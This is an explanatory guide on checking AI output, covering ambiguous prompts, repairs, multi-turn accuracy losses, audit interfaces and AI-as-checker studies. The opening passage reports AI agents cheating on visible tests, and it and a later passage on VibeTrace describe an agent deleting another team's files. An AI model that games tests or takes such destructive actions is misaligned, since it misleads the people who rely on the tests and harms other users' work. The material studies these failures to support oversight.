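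Few tasks come with a proof, and ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs because they try only some of the possible cases. Agents can also exploit these tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

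A developer can make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't see them. But even a complete set of tests for the delivery charges would cover only the charges. If the agent deleted another team's files while working, every test could still pass.

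## Choosing between accepting, repairing and changing the intent

A user who thinks a response isn't right has to decide what to do about it. The problem may be in the system, the prompt or the user's intent, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### One figure, three verdicts

Gordon and colleagues mention a user who asks a spreadsheet tool to "calculate average monthly sales". The tool writes code that divides sales by 12, which looks reasonable because a year has 12 months.

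Suppose a seaside gift shop closes from January to March and took $108,000 last year. The tool gives the owner average monthly sales of $9,000, but the shop averaged $12,000 a month over the nine months it was open.

Whether $9,000 is a mistake depends on what she wants it for.

- **Paying the rent.** She pays rent in all 12 months, so $9,000 is the right figure to compare it with. She can accept the response.
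- **Briefing a new manager.** She wants to tell the manager what the shop takes in an average month of trading. The figure is a quarter too low, and she needs to repair it.
- **Hiring an assistant.** She wants to know whether she can pay a second assistant from April to December. The shop took $6,000 in April and $23,000 in December, so neither average tells her whether she would run short in the quiet months. She asked the wrong question and needs to change her intent.

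These are findings A, B and C of the prompt-response-audit cycle, and here the same number could lead to any of them. She can't tell which one applies by checking the arithmetic, because $108,000 divided by 12 is $9,000.

She might also accept a figure she knows is wrong. If she only needs to know whether the shop averages less than $20,000 a month, $9,000 and $12,000 lead to the same decision.

### Four causes and their remedies

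When the figure doesn't suit her purpose, there are four possible causes.

| Cause | What happened in the shop example | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The system misread the request | The file lists sales for the nine open months, and the owner meant those months, but the system averaged over the calendar year | Prompt again and spell out the meaning |
| The system understood but executed badly | The system stated that it would divide by the number of months open, then divided by 12 | Correct the formula by hand, or point out the faulty step |
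| The prompt left something out | The file has only the annual total, and the owner never mentioned the winter closure | Add the missing fact, or start afresh if several facts are missing |
| The user now wants something else | Seeing a single average made the owner realise that she needs the quiet months | Revise the intent and ask the new question, preferably in a new chat |

Users can also stop using AI for the task. This makes sense when the same mistake remains after several repairs, when they can't check the result, or when doing the task themselves takes less time than explaining it. The owner, for example, can divide 108,000 by nine on her phone faster than she can write another prompt.

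To find the cause, she can first ask whether a perfect answer to her prompt would be useful. If not, she needs a different question. If it would, she can ask whether a careful stranger could have got the answer from the prompt and the file alone. If the stranger would have needed to know about the winter closure, the prompt left something out. Otherwise, she should compare the system's description of the task with what she meant. If they differ, the system probably misread the prompt. If they match, it probably did the task badly. She should also check the formula, because the system may not have done what it described.

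Misreadings and omissions overlap, since a stranger might also be unsure what "monthly" means. The overlap matters little because she would clarify the prompt either way. Confusing the other causes wastes more time. If the system interpreted the prompt correctly but made a mistake in the formula, rewording the prompt may not help, while changing one number in the formula would. If she needs information about the quiet months, she won't get it from even a perfect average.

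### Why the diagnosis is hard

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) argues that using generative AI requires a lot of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. It compares the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know the goal, break it into tasks, judge the results with the right amount of confidence and change the plan when it isn't working.

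After a poor response, the user has to work out whether the prompt was unclear, the settings were wrong, the system is bad at this kind of task, or the response was just unlucky. They can then change the prompt, change an earlier prompt, split the task into parts or send the same prompt again. The result is hard to learn from because responses vary from one attempt to the next, and changing one part of a prompt can alter an unrelated part of the response.

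The shop owner can check whether the first answer was bad luck by sending the same prompt in a new chat. If she gets $12,000 this time, the system can interpret her prompt either way. She should then state which months she means rather than just keep the answer she prefers.

Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study in which people without expertise in prompting tried to improve a chatbot. They drew confident conclusions from a few attempts, and avoided some kinds of prompt even after the interviewer had shown that they worked. In another study, manufacturing designers weren't sure whether they or the system should deal with errors. In a third, programmers preferred to rewrite all of the AI-written code themselves rather than review and repair it. These examples make the argument plausible, but they don't show how often people misdiagnose a bad response, or whether the programmers would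 have saved time by repairing the code.

### Why the intent is often unfinished

If the owner had calculated the average herself, she would have had to type the number to divide by, and she would probably have noticed that she had to choose between 9 and 12. She skipped that step by giving the task to an AI system.

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, develop a theory about this problem. It builds on the work of the designer Donald Norman, who described two "gulfs" between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting a machine to do what one wants, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what it did. Language models narrow the first, since users can simply write what they want. But users must then know what they want in enough detail to write it. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's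 first, rough intention and a prompt that would get a good result. It has three parts:

- **The capability gap** is not knowing how to set up the task so that the system can do it. The owner hasn't thought about how to treat the winter closure.
- **The instruction gap** is not knowing how to word the request. The owner knows which months she means but doesn't notice that "monthly" has two readings.
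- **The intentionality gap** is not knowing what to expect from a good response. The owner has no rough figure in mind, so $9,000 looks as plausible as $12,000.

Subramonyam and colleagues compare planning a request in detail to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People forget steps they would remember if they had the bread in front of them. Planning also takes effort, so many users just state their goal and see what comes back. That's reasonable if they only need a satisfactory answer.

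Users may anchor on the first response and keep polishing it without considering a different kind of answer. The shop owner could ask for a dollar sign, a comparison with last year and a chart, and end up with a well-presented number that doesn't help her decide about the assistant. Subramonyam and colleagues expect this to happen more to people whose intentions were vague to begin with, but they didn't test this.

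*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge, and calls for models that understand users better and interfaces that make the models easier to guide. A better model might infer which months the owner means, but she would still have to mention that she is thinking of hiring someone.

### When the standard changes

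People can also change their standards while judging responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners who had built software on language models to create automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The participants marked responses as good or bad, and a tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

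Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad response, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any response that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

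Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way people need criteria to judge responses but discover those criteria through judging. The researchers doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because the criteria changed in response to what the model produced. The study was small, though, and most participants were working on a task the researchers had given them. People probably have firmer standards for their own work.

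Some of this drift comes from learning, as when the participant who noticed the hashtags found a real gap in the instructions. Lowering the requirement from "all" to "most" is more doubtful. The change is an improvement if whoever uses the list can tolerate an occasional common noun, but if participants made it only because the model kept failing the stricter test, they have adjusted the standard to fit the output.

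The shop owner faces the same risk if she sees $9,000 and decides she must have meant calendar months. She can test the new standard by trying to justify it without mentioning the response, for example by pointing out that she pays rent all year. She can also ask whether she would have accepted $12,000 just as readily for the same purpose. If so, she hasn't really checked either figure. Writing down the purpose and a rough expected answer before prompting makes it harder to fool herself on both tests.

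If the owner changes her standard, she should also apply the new one to work she has already judged. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they see more answers and then regrade the earlier ones. If she now wants calendar months, she should recalculate last year's figure that way before comparing it with the new one.

Refusing to change a standard can also be a mistake. One participant twice marked a response as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad, which is a form of underreliance.

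### What happens when users ask for a correction

Dissatisfied users often tell the system that it is wrong without saying whether it misread the request, made a slip or lacked a fact. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples of frustrated messages to ChatGPT, such as "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong". Such messages were among the strongest signs that a user would not stay engaged. Some users supplied the answer they believed was right and told ChatGPT to give it next time. If ChatGPT then agrees, its agreement doesn't show them whether the answer is correct.

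Potts and Sudhof found that most users whose request fails don't complain openly. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier work on repair in which one of the most helpful things a system could do was offer the user a set of options, although this cluttered the screen. If the system had asked the shop owner to choose between "per calendar month" and "per month open", she would have seen the ambiguity before she got a wrong figure.

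What people write after a bad response doesn't show whether their repairs succeed. The most detailed evidence on that comes from simulations.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, the user asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one at a time in later messages. An AI model played the user, and the researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

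The models scored an average of 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces as a list in one prompt, they kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Over several messages, the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers.

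The researchers also tried restating the requirements. These are average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks for two OpenAI models:

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces as a list in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
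| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything in the same chat rescued about 43% of the GPT-4o conversations that would otherwise have failed. But a single prompt with the same information did much better, presumably because the chat contained no earlier wrong answers.

Results also varied more between attempts. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and measured the gap between a model's good runs and its bad ones. In the split conversations, that gap more than doubled, to about 50 points, while scores in the good runs fell by only 16%. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore do much better with another attempt.

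The researchers advise users to start a new chat when one goes badly, and to put all the requirements in the first message. Users can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and paste the result into the new chat. This is sensible, but the single-prompt scores came from lists of requirements that the researchers had checked. A model's own summary could leave out a requirement or include an assumption the user never made, so the user should read it before pasting it.

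Warning models that the request would probably arrive in pieces raised scores by only about one point in the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference. A translation task was an exception to the general pattern. The two models tested on it did about as well when the text arrived a few sentences at a time, probably because they could translate each batch without revising the others. Repairs that affect only one part of a response may be similarly safe.

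In early 2026 Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The simulated users only added information, so Laban suspected that losses would be larger with users who change their minds.

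Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They gave 125 tasks to eight recent models, using simulated users who replaced some requirements and withdrew others before asking for a final answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 60.8% of the tasks fully right when the final request came in one prompt, 37.6% in the conversations with the fewest changes, and 22.4% in those with the most. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 59.2%, 34.4% and 18.4%.

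Changing the request lowered scores much more than lengthening the conversation did. In one comparison, the average score was 77.8 out of 100 for a single prompt, 73.4 for a conversation with no changes, and 46.9 for a conversation with the same number of messages in which the request changed. These conditions are harsh, since few people revise a request as often as the simulated users did, but even the mildest version caused a large drop.

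In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the correct final list of requirements but left the old conversation in place. The model scored 54.9, up from 36.7 without the list but far below the 77.8 for a single prompt. If the shop owner no longer wants an average, she should therefore ask for the monthly figures in a new chat.

Researchers disagree about why long conversations go wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes this to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Its remedy, a separate component that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions, reduced the losses. But in Zhang and colleagues' test, the model still did worse when it had the right list, which suggests that misunderstanding is only part of the explanation.

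Models show a similar decline on questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on the next ones, and every other model tested also did worse after the first question. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because follow-up questions may simply be harder, but it still suggests that the second answer is worth checking even when the first was good.

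### Why every repair needs another audit

A repair can fix one mistake and create others. Suppose the gift shop is one row in a spreadsheet of several shops. The owner tells the system to divide by nine, and it changes the formula for the whole column. The seasonal gift shop now shows the correct $12,000, but another shop, which is open all year and took $144,000, now shows $16,000 instead of the correct $12,000. If she looks only at the figure she complained about, the repair seems to have worked. A better repair would add a column for the number of months each shop was open and divide by that.

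Models can also damage parts of a document that nobody asked them to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. They gave each model an edit and then an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model had to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by category and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was damage.

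After one such pair of edits, the three best models kept 94% to 97% of the original content, measured with a scoring method designed for each field. After ten pairs, they kept about 75% on average. The damage usually came from a few severe errors. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it intact.

These edits were much more demanding than changing a 12 to a 9, so an ordinary repair should do less damage. Newer models may also do better. But each edit took place in a separate session, so pasting a document into a new chat doesn't protect the document.

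The second audit can be shorter than the first if the user compares the old and new versions. They should check that the repair did what they wanted, that anything calculated from a repaired figure has also changed, and that nothing else has. Many word processors and code editors can highlight the differences. Making a small repair by hand reduces this work, because the user knows exactly what they changed.

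### When a fresh start is cheaper

A fresh start gets rid of old misunderstandings, but it also throws away text that the user has already checked. A simple model with invented figures shows how these costs compare. On average, a method that works with probability s takes 1/s attempts, so the expected times are:

- **Repairing in the same chat: k/s**, where k is the time to write and check each repair and s is the chance that it works.
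- **Starting afresh: f + m/r**, where f is the time to write a complete new prompt, m is the time to check each new response in full, and r is the chance that the response is good enough.

Suppose a repair works 40% of the time, and a new prompt works 80% of the time but takes three minutes to write.

| | Short answer | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write and check each repair | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
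| Time to check each new response | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected time for repairing | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Expected time for starting afresh | 9.25 minutes | 78 minutes |

Starting over is faster for the short answer, but repairing is much faster for the long report because the user doesn't have to check the whole thing again. Correcting either one by hand would be faster still if she could do it in eight minutes, including the check.

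The model assumes that each attempt has the same chance of working, which probably overestimates the chance that repairs in the same chat will work. Two failed repairs are evidence that the user has misdiagnosed the problem or that the conversation itself is making the repair harder. With a long report, she can then paste the parts she has already checked into a new chat, along with a complete statement of what still needs to change. The new chat omits the earlier confusing exchanges, and she can compare the new version with the old one instead of rereading it all.

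## Interfaces that help a person check

Software that highlights the differences between two versions of a document makes a repair quicker to check, and it doesn't need AI. More elaborate co-audit tools show how the system interpreted a request, display intermediate results, point to doubtful passages, supply evidence or slow the user down. Researchers have mostly tested them on small groups, and some studies recorded whether people liked a tool but not whether it helped them catch mistakes.

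### Showing how the system read the request

The owner of the gift shop asked for average monthly sales and got a number with no sign of how the tool had calculated it. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel add-in that would have told her. They call the method grounded abstraction matching:

1. The user types a request in ordinary words.
2. A language model turns it into Python code, which the add-in runs but doesn't display.
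3. A separate program, which is not a language model, translates the code back into numbered steps in plain English.
4. The user reads the steps, edits any that are wrong and submits them as a new request.

Gordon and colleagues give two steps for the shop owner's request: create a column for the monthly average, then divide sales by 12. She could see the 12 and change it to 9.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a journalist who has a table of astronauts, the hours each spent in space and a list of their missions. She asks for each astronaut's average mission length, but some of the resulting cells are empty. The steps show that the code divided the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle missions, appears in the list, so astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell. Joseph Acaba, who flew one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, would get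 a plausible but wrong average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. The journalist edits the step so that it counts every mission.

Fixed rules translate the code into steps, so the steps describe what the code does, whereas a language model's account of its own work might not. Editing the steps is less reliable because the language model has to turn them back into code. When the researchers resubmitted steps unchanged, the new code gave the same result only about 85% of the time.

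Twenty-four people tested the add-in. Half saw the steps, and half used a version that encouraged good prompting habits, such as breaking a task into parts and stating what kind of result they expected. Everyone completed all three spreadsheet tasks. The people who saw the steps took 33 minutes on average and the others took 28, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who saw the steps were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it. In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and one noticed immediately that the code had searched the column of host cities instead of winners. Participants also said the steps made them trust the results more. But everyone finished every task, so the study can't show whether the steps helped people catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

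### Showing intermediate results

A user can read an accurate description of generated code and still miss a mistake in the code. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Kim, an analyst who wants a column of people's initials. The generated code takes the first letter of each person's first, middle and last names. The plain-English description of the code is accurate and sounds right, but two of the 11 people in the table have no middle name, and the code returns nothing for them.

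ColDeco, another Excel add-in, helps users find this by grouping similar rows. It labels the values in each row, for example as empty, positive or an error, and groups the rows that have the same labels. It then shows one example from each group. Kim sees one group of nine rows with initials and another of two rows without them. Without these groups, she could easily scroll past the blanks in a table of 11,000 rows.

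To find the cause, she splits the calculation into helper columns, one for each part. The column that joins the first and middle initials is empty for the same two people, while the column of last initials is fine. She splits the faulty column again and finds that the missing middle initial made the rest fail.

Grouping works less well when the code makes the same mistake in every row. If a table lists several shops' annual sales and the code divides each figure by 12, the rows will probably form a single group. The result will look consistent even if some shops close for the winter.

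Ferdowsi and colleagues tried the tool with 24 spreadsheet users, who could find faults in generated code without reading it. The users found each feature useful but preferred having them all together. They particularly liked the helper columns, and wanted to know more about how the tool chose its example rows. Without knowing what the groups are based on, a user can't tell what kinds of mistake they would miss.

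### Pointing to doubtful parts

In a long response, the user also has to decide which parts to check. Gordon and colleagues describe an AI search tool, built by Spatharioti and colleagues in 2023, that coloured the measurements in its answers according to the language model's confidence in them. The tool decided which numbers to mark as doubtful using the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text it might write next. Overall, the colours helped people spot wrong information faster.

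These probabilities measure how expected a piece of text is, not whether it is true. If a model has learned a common error, it may assign the wrong figure a high probability, and the tool would then colour that figure as reliable.

Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, studied what happens when highlighting misses a fault. Their tool learned from spreadsheets with known faults, without using a language model, and highlights formulas that resemble the faulty ones, for example because they refer to many other cells. The researchers planted faults in a real spreadsheet, including some they knew the tool wouldn't highlight, and asked 59 people to find them.

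People who had the tool that highlighted faults tended to stop checking too early. They mostly missed the faults it hadn't highlighted, and they could end up finding fewer faults than people with no tool. When the tool displayed a warning about its limits, people looked more carefully and missed fewer faults. General warnings that AI makes mistakes have had weak effects, but this one described a specific weakness in the tool people were using.

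Highlighting possible mistakes can lead a reader to catch fewer of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a report contains ten mistakes, and a reader without help catches six. With highlighting, she catches 90% of the mistakes it marks but only 10% of the others, because she skims the unmarked text. If the tool marks eight of the ten, she catches 7.4 on average. If it marks five, she catches five on average, one fewer than without the tool. If she read the unmarked text as carefully as before, marking even one mistake would help.

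Designers can't solve this just by highlighting more of the text, because if most lines are highlighted, the highlighting doesn't show the reader where to start.

A response can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The size of the effect depended on the wording.

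### Supplying evidence

Kim and colleagues found in their experiment that links to sources can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. But the reader still has to find the right paragraph in the source. Some tools display the relevant passages, and others have an AI explain why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches with giving people the whole source.

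Researchers asked 162 people in the United States to check 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. They had instructed an AI model to make about 30% of the answers plausible but wrong. Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation. The researchers had requested explanations that justified the answer, but some described the answer as wrong.

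| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

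The last two rows, which matter most to a reviewer, are estimates calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates. People with AI explanations caught only about two in five wrong answers. They still scored well overall because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly everything. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so someone who looked only at speed and accuracy would choose the explanations.

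On these estimates, d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The explanations seem to have made people much less suspicious without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The passages made people slightly more suspicious than the full article did and saved about 13 seconds per judgement. The passages are a good choice if missing a mistake is worse than raising a false alarm.

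Passages are less useful for checking an answer that draws on the whole article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with AI explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, although the second difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary covers, so the reader can't confirm all of it or see what it left out.

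The participants had no stake in the results, and professionals might be harder to persuade. An explanation that gives the evidence for and against an answer might also do less harm than one written to defend it.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried showing the evidence before the answer. In their earlier trial with an ordinary chat window and tables of evidence, students tended to read the answer first and then look for entries that matched it. One student said the answer looked right after checking "a couple of strings of information".

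VArify answers questions about food and health from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. It first shows a summary of the evidence and a diagram of the links. The answer stays hidden until the user ticks a box confirming they have reviewed the evidence. The user can open a link to read the supporting sentence from a paper. They can also correct a term the system misinterpreted or remove irrelevant evidence, then ask for a new answer.

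Six food-science researchers tried it. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. According to the source, experimenters had injected the curcumin into the blueberries. The same researcher also found that a question about heart disease had produced little evidence because the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the term brought up more results.

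One participant found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the tick box. An AI model also writes the summary of the evidence, so the summary could leave something out and mislead the user before the answer appears. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group and say their study doesn't show that VArify improves checking. They also point out that if the system fails to retrieve a fact that the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

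### Laying out reasoning and agent records

Language models often present their reasoning as a block of text, which makes it easy to skim past a mistake. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested three other layouts on 125 undergraduates. One revealed the text a step at a time, one set out the reasoning like a simple computer program, and one drew it as a diagram with lines connecting the quantities. All three kept the problem in view and gave each quantity its own colour.

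One problem asks for the area in square feet of a floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. A solution that forgot to convert inches to feet would multiply 60 by 120 and give 7,200. A diagram could show the reader that the two measurements in inches lead to the area with no conversion in between.

Each student reviewed ten solutions in one layout, decided whether each was right and identified the faulty step in any that were wrong.

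| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a student can't locate a mistake through suspicion alone. All three new layouts beat ordinary text on that measure. The differences in time between any two layouts could be due to chance.

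Each new layout changed several things at once, so the study can't show whether the colours, the controls or the diagram helped most. The researchers also prepared the displays in advance from solutions whose mistakes they already knew. In everyday use, software would have to convert each new response into a diagram, and could introduce or remove a mistake when it did.

The record of an agent's work can be far longer than a maths solution. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. Each symbol stands for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Larger symbols mark actions that took longer, and failed actions appear in red. Clicking a symbol opens the matching part of the record. The user can also go back to an earlier step, give new instructions and have the agent continue from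 there without redoing the earlier work.

In one case, a user asked an agent to compare two designs and present the comparison as a web page, and the diagram showed three failures. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two explained why the page was missing. The agent had no permission to use the tool for writing files, and its attempt to save its notes another way also failed.

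Yan and colleagues tested the VibeTrace display on 20 people who had used coding agents. The participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about real trajectories, such as where the agent had gone wrong and why. Each person saw half the trajectories in VibeTrace and half in an ordinary text log. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

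These are large improvements, but people knew from the questions what to look for. A developer reviewing finished work has to notice the problem first. Red symbols also mark only failed actions. When the agent in Gray Swan's storage test deleted another team's file, the command worked, so a display like this would show the deletion as an ordinary successful step.

### Slowing the user down

VArify's tick box is a mild example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept a response. A stronger version requires users to give their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. For example, the team lead might have to list the decisions she remembers from the meeting before she can open the summary.

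Welzel and Vincent report that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, but often lowered usability and satisfaction. This is a problem for companies that choose features by asking users what they like. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people rated the AI explanations more useful than the full article (4.5 versus 4.1 out of 5), even though they missed far more mistakes with the explanations.

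Asking for an initial judgement could also cause underreliance. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it, just as the fact-checkers described earlier trusted their own research too much. The extra step makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and the user knows enough to make a reasonable first guess.

Welzel and Vincent tried an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a trial with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of how much they were borrowing. That could help writers who want to sound like themselves, but they can't tell from the similarity score whether the borrowed sentences are true.

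### Whether more information means better checking

Showing people more does not always help them check better, though most of these tools are based on the idea that it does. The AI explanations gave people more to read about each answer, but people still missed most of the wrong ones. Visual displays can mislead too. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which even experts on databases like theirs trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations.

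One way to judge a tool is by whether its display would look different if the response were wrong. For example, if code divides by the wrong number, that number appears in the plain-English steps, and if an answer contains a made-up figure, the figure won't be in the source passage. Helper columns and a record of an agent's actions can reveal a mismatch in the same way. These features make mistakes easier to find because the user doesn't have to redo the task.

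A persuasive explanation, neat formatting or a general statement that the system is confident can make the user more confident without giving them anything to check.

Highlighting makes the marked mistakes in a document easier to find, but it can also convince the reader that the rest of the document is fine. Readers can't tell from how confident they feel whether this is happening. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants with AI explanations were about as sure of their judgements as the other participants.

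Gordon and colleagues recommend that co-audit tools state which types of mistake they can handle. For the team lead's table of supplier payments, a message that the tool had added up the rows but hadn't checked for missing invoices would be more useful than a green tick, because she would know to check the bank statement herself.

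## Using a second AI system as a checker

A user can also ask an AI system to do the checking. Gordon and colleagues begin their design principles for co-audit tools by warning against relying on a language model alone to audit its own work. Their example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a 2023 court filing and got invented cases with invented quotations.

The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, tried to check the cases with ChatGPT. According to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, he asked it whether one of the cases was real, what its source was, and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw. Looking them up there would have exposed the problem, but he didn't.

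In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. According to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023), the lawyers also had to notify their client and every judge whom the filing had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

Many similar cases have followed. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The list leaves out fake citations that never led to a court decision, so the true number must be higher.

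### Why a second opinion may repeat the mistake

Schwartz questioned the system that had made the mistake. Users can also check responses with AI in other ways, and they can combine these methods.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | A slip that varies from one attempt to the next | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Ask a separate model | A mistake peculiar to the first model | A mistake both models make |
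| Give a model tools to look things up or run tests | A mistake that changes the result of the lookup or test | Anything the lookup or test doesn't cover |
| Have a model write criticisms for a person to judge | A mistake the person can confirm once the model points to it | A mistake the model doesn't mention |

Asking a model the same question again catches mistakes best when they are random. Gordon and colleagues describe ChatProtect, a tool that has a model answer several times and looks for disagreements. A model that makes up a court case may well give different details each time. But if it has learned a common misconception, or misreads the request the same way every time, its answers will agree and all be wrong.

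A separate model helps less than a separate person might, because AI models learn from much of the same text. Suppose an assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 meeting summaries, and a second model has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. Ten mistakes remain, and a third model of the same quality would cut that to two. But suppose 30 of the 50 come from a misunderstanding that all three models share. The second model catches 16 of the other 20, which leaves 34 mistakes, and adding the third leaves about 31.

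*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI oversight gets weaker when the checker and the system it checks make related errors, and evidence that AI judges favour their own output. Even so, self-review is common when the code under AI review was written by AI. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 conversations in 300 software projects in which AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own code.

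Letting the agent write its own tests doesn't solve this. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a program reject any value other than true or false. It added a rule and a test for the rule, but the number 1 still got through, because the programming language Python treats 1 as equal to true. An agent that overlooks this when writing the rule will probably overlook it in the test too.

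### Catching bugs and inventing them

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early model built to write criticisms for people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe making it by training a GPT-4 model to review code written by ChatGPT. To know what a good review should find, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least one time in three.

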